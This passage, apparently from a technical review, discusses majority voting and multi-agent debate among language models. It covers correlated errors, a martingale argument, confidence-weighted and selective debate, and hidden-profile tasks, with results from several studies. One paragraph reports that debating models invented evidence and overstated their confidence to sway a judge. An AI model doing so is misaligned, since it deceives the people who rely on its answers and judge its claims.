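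A panel whose members differ widely in accuracy can easily do worse than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in October 2026. The models' most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help.

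That conclusion is too strong. Gemini's lead is clear only because the questions came with answers. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who didn't know which model was best would have done much better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

They also argue that the vote captures far less than the models' combined knowledge, because 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. But each question had four options, so if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

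One can look for judges that fail differently instead of adding more judges. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their responses to the same open-ended prompts. Two responses share patterns if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After removing the effects of response length and of which characters appeared, Tieman and Markou found that models with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Differences in meaning between the responses predicted no further reduction in shared errors. Under a majority vote, panels of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than panels of similar ability.

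### Debate among copies of one model

Models can also exchange arguments before they vote. In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's responses and answer again. After a few rounds, the most common answer wins. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that under certain assumptions this exchange doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer.

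Their model treats each agent's belief like an urn of balls. Suppose an urn starts with four balls for the right answer and six for wrong ones. The agent then answers correctly with probability 0.4. Five such agents answer, and each adds one ball to its urn for every answer it sees, including its own. If two of the five answers are right, the urn holds 6 right balls out of 15, which is still 0.4. If four are right, the belief rises to 0.53, and if none are, it falls to 0.27. On average, 40% of the added balls are for the right answer, so the expected belief stays at 0.4 in every round, which makes the process a *martingale*.

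The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. This is true of identical copies that all read each other's answers. The copies learn nothing about the truth from one another because their answers, like repeated samples, are random draws from a distribution each copy already has.

Debate can still change the result of the final vote. Suppose each of five agents is right 60% of the time. If they vote without talking, the majority is right 68% of the time. If debate always brings them to the same answer but leaves their average accuracy at 60%, the vote is right only 60% of the time. If each agent is right 40% of the time, the same kind of debate raises the vote's accuracy from 32% to 40%. In both cases, the agents stop making separate errors, so the vote no longer amplifies the more common answer.

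Choi and colleagues tested five-agent debates on seven question sets, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which every agent sees all the responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
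| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly constant from round to round, as the theory predicts. For Qwen, the advantage of voting without debate came entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. The two methods were level on the other six sets. For Llama, voting without debate was still about 2.5 percentage points ahead with arithmetic excluded.

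Qwen scored 67% on arithmetic after three rounds of debate, compared with 81% for a single answer. That drop would be hard to explain if debate were neutral, so debate probably did some harm. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped a little in medicine, where the best debate scored 84.2% and a vote scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, with roles such as mathematician and lawyer, the vote scored 93.7% and debate scored 89.0%.

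### Ways to make debate more than neutral

The urn model includes only the agents' answers, while real agents also read each other's arguments. If an agent can check an argument, as anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, a right answer should persuade it more often than a wrong one, and the expected belief in the right answer would rise. Choi and colleagues estimated the most that this advantage could add by preventing agents from changing their answers once they were right, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. This raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%. When they used the majority's answer in place of the right one, debate improved to between 74% and 76%, still below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

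In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents instead state their confidence, and confident answers count for more. If each right answer in the urn example adds 0.8 of a ball on average and each wrong one adds 0.5, the expected belief rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 in the first round. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief drifts towards the right answer whenever confidence is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. The extra information comes from the link between confidence and correctness. That link has to be established first, which Zhu and colleagues did by training the agents on questions with known answers.

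Their second change is to start the debate with more varied answers. They sample ten and keep five that differ as much as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. It does not make agents better at recognising the right answer, and it may hurt on easy questions, because picking distinct answers removes repeated copies of the most common one. Their proof that variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

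With both changes, debate beat a vote by about two percentage points, averaged over six sets of questions. Part of that gain comes from training on correct answers, which the voting agents did not receive. A fairer comparison is with agents that had similar training but no reward for stating their confidence accurately. Compared with those agents, the gain was about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

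The instructions given to debaters also affect whether their disagreement is informative. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of different models looked for errors in GPT-4's answers. When they were told to reach agreement, the stronger model often gave up a correct judgement to match the weaker model's, so the informative disagreement was lost. When they had to defend assigned sides, they invented evidence and overstated their confidence to persuade the judge. On average, both kinds of debate did worse than the better model working alone.

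A third version, which required debaters to quote exactly and supply evidence the other had missed, was the only one to beat the better model on average. Chen, Niu and colleagues see much more room for improvement, because a perfect judge who always sided with the correct debater would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. These figures are only an upper limit, since a perfect judge would reduce errors even if both debaters were guessing. If two people each answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, such a judge would halve their error rate.

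Another option is to debate only some questions. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a lead model answers first and consults others only if the token probabilities in its answer suggest doubt. Yoa and colleagues draw on a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a vote if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true answer better than any other. This doesn't conflict with the martingale result, because Hu and colleagues assume that agents are more likely to be persuaded by an answer if it is right, while the martingale result assumes that they aren't.

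The gain from selective debate is at least the product of three numbers: how often the lead model is uncertain, how often one of the models consulted in those cases has the right answer, and how much that answer raises accuracy. If these are 30%, 50% and 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 points. This assumes that consulting the other models does no harm when none of them is right. In the experiments, the method outperformed voting and full debate while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single model.

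Selective debate saves compute by accepting the lead model's answer whenever that model is confident, so it misses the model's confident errors. Hamidieh and colleagues found that these are the errors other models are best at exposing. A system could use debate for uncertain answers and check confident ones against one sample from a different model, which takes much less compute than a debate.

### Agents that hold different facts

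Debate is more useful when the agents start with different evidence. Psychologists study this with *hidden profile* tasks, in which every member of a group knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also knows a private fact. The group can identify the right choice only by combining the private facts. According to a 2012 meta-analysis described in *Consilience* (2026), human groups do poorly at this because they spend more time on what everyone already knows than on what only one member knows.

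Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a massive fire blocks the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

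Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, so the models could usually do the reasoning. The agents used private facts well once someone mentioned them, but they often settled on the answer the shared facts suggested before the private facts came up. Larger groups did worse. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

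The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with people on three of the tasks.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | One participant with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Discussion helped both GPT-4.1 and people, unlike the exchange between identical copies in the urn model, because a message could contain something its reader did not know. GPT-4.1 recovered about a third of the accuracy that having all the facts would have given it, and people recovered about half.

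These tasks exaggerate how often groups fail in ordinary work, where shared facts don't usually point to the wrong answer. For most of the tasks, the researchers also required that GPT-4.1 nearly always fail with partial information and nearly always succeed with all of it. Groups did substantially better, across several model families, when a simple protocol gave their discussion more structure.

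The informative differences in these groups were in the evidence and hardly appeared in the answers. Before discussion, nearly all the GPT-4.1 agents chose wrongly, so a vote would have produced a mistake with near-unanimous support. The two people who had each seen one of two coins were in a similar position. An observer who compares only the agents' conclusions would miss the evidence they could have shared.

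Forecasting systems face the opposite problem when each run searches the web separately and the evidence it finds does affect its answer. Suppose ten runs estimate the chance that a parliament passes a bill by Friday. Nine put it at 60%. The tenth puts it at 5%, because it alone found a notice that parliament has adjourned until next month. The average is 54.5%, and a median or a vote would ignore the tenth run. The outlier is the most informative forecast, but, as with the forecasters who heard about a coin toss, a reader can't tell that from the numbers alone.

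The comparison that Li, Naito and Shirado used for their groups would also work here. A fresh run would receive all the pages that the ten runs found and make a new forecast. If that forecast is about 5%, the disagreement came from the adjournment notice, and the runs that missed it should change their forecasts. If it is near 60%, the tenth run probably misread something or found an irrelevant page. Repeating this over many questions and comparing the forecasts with what happened would show how often such disagreements are worth following up.
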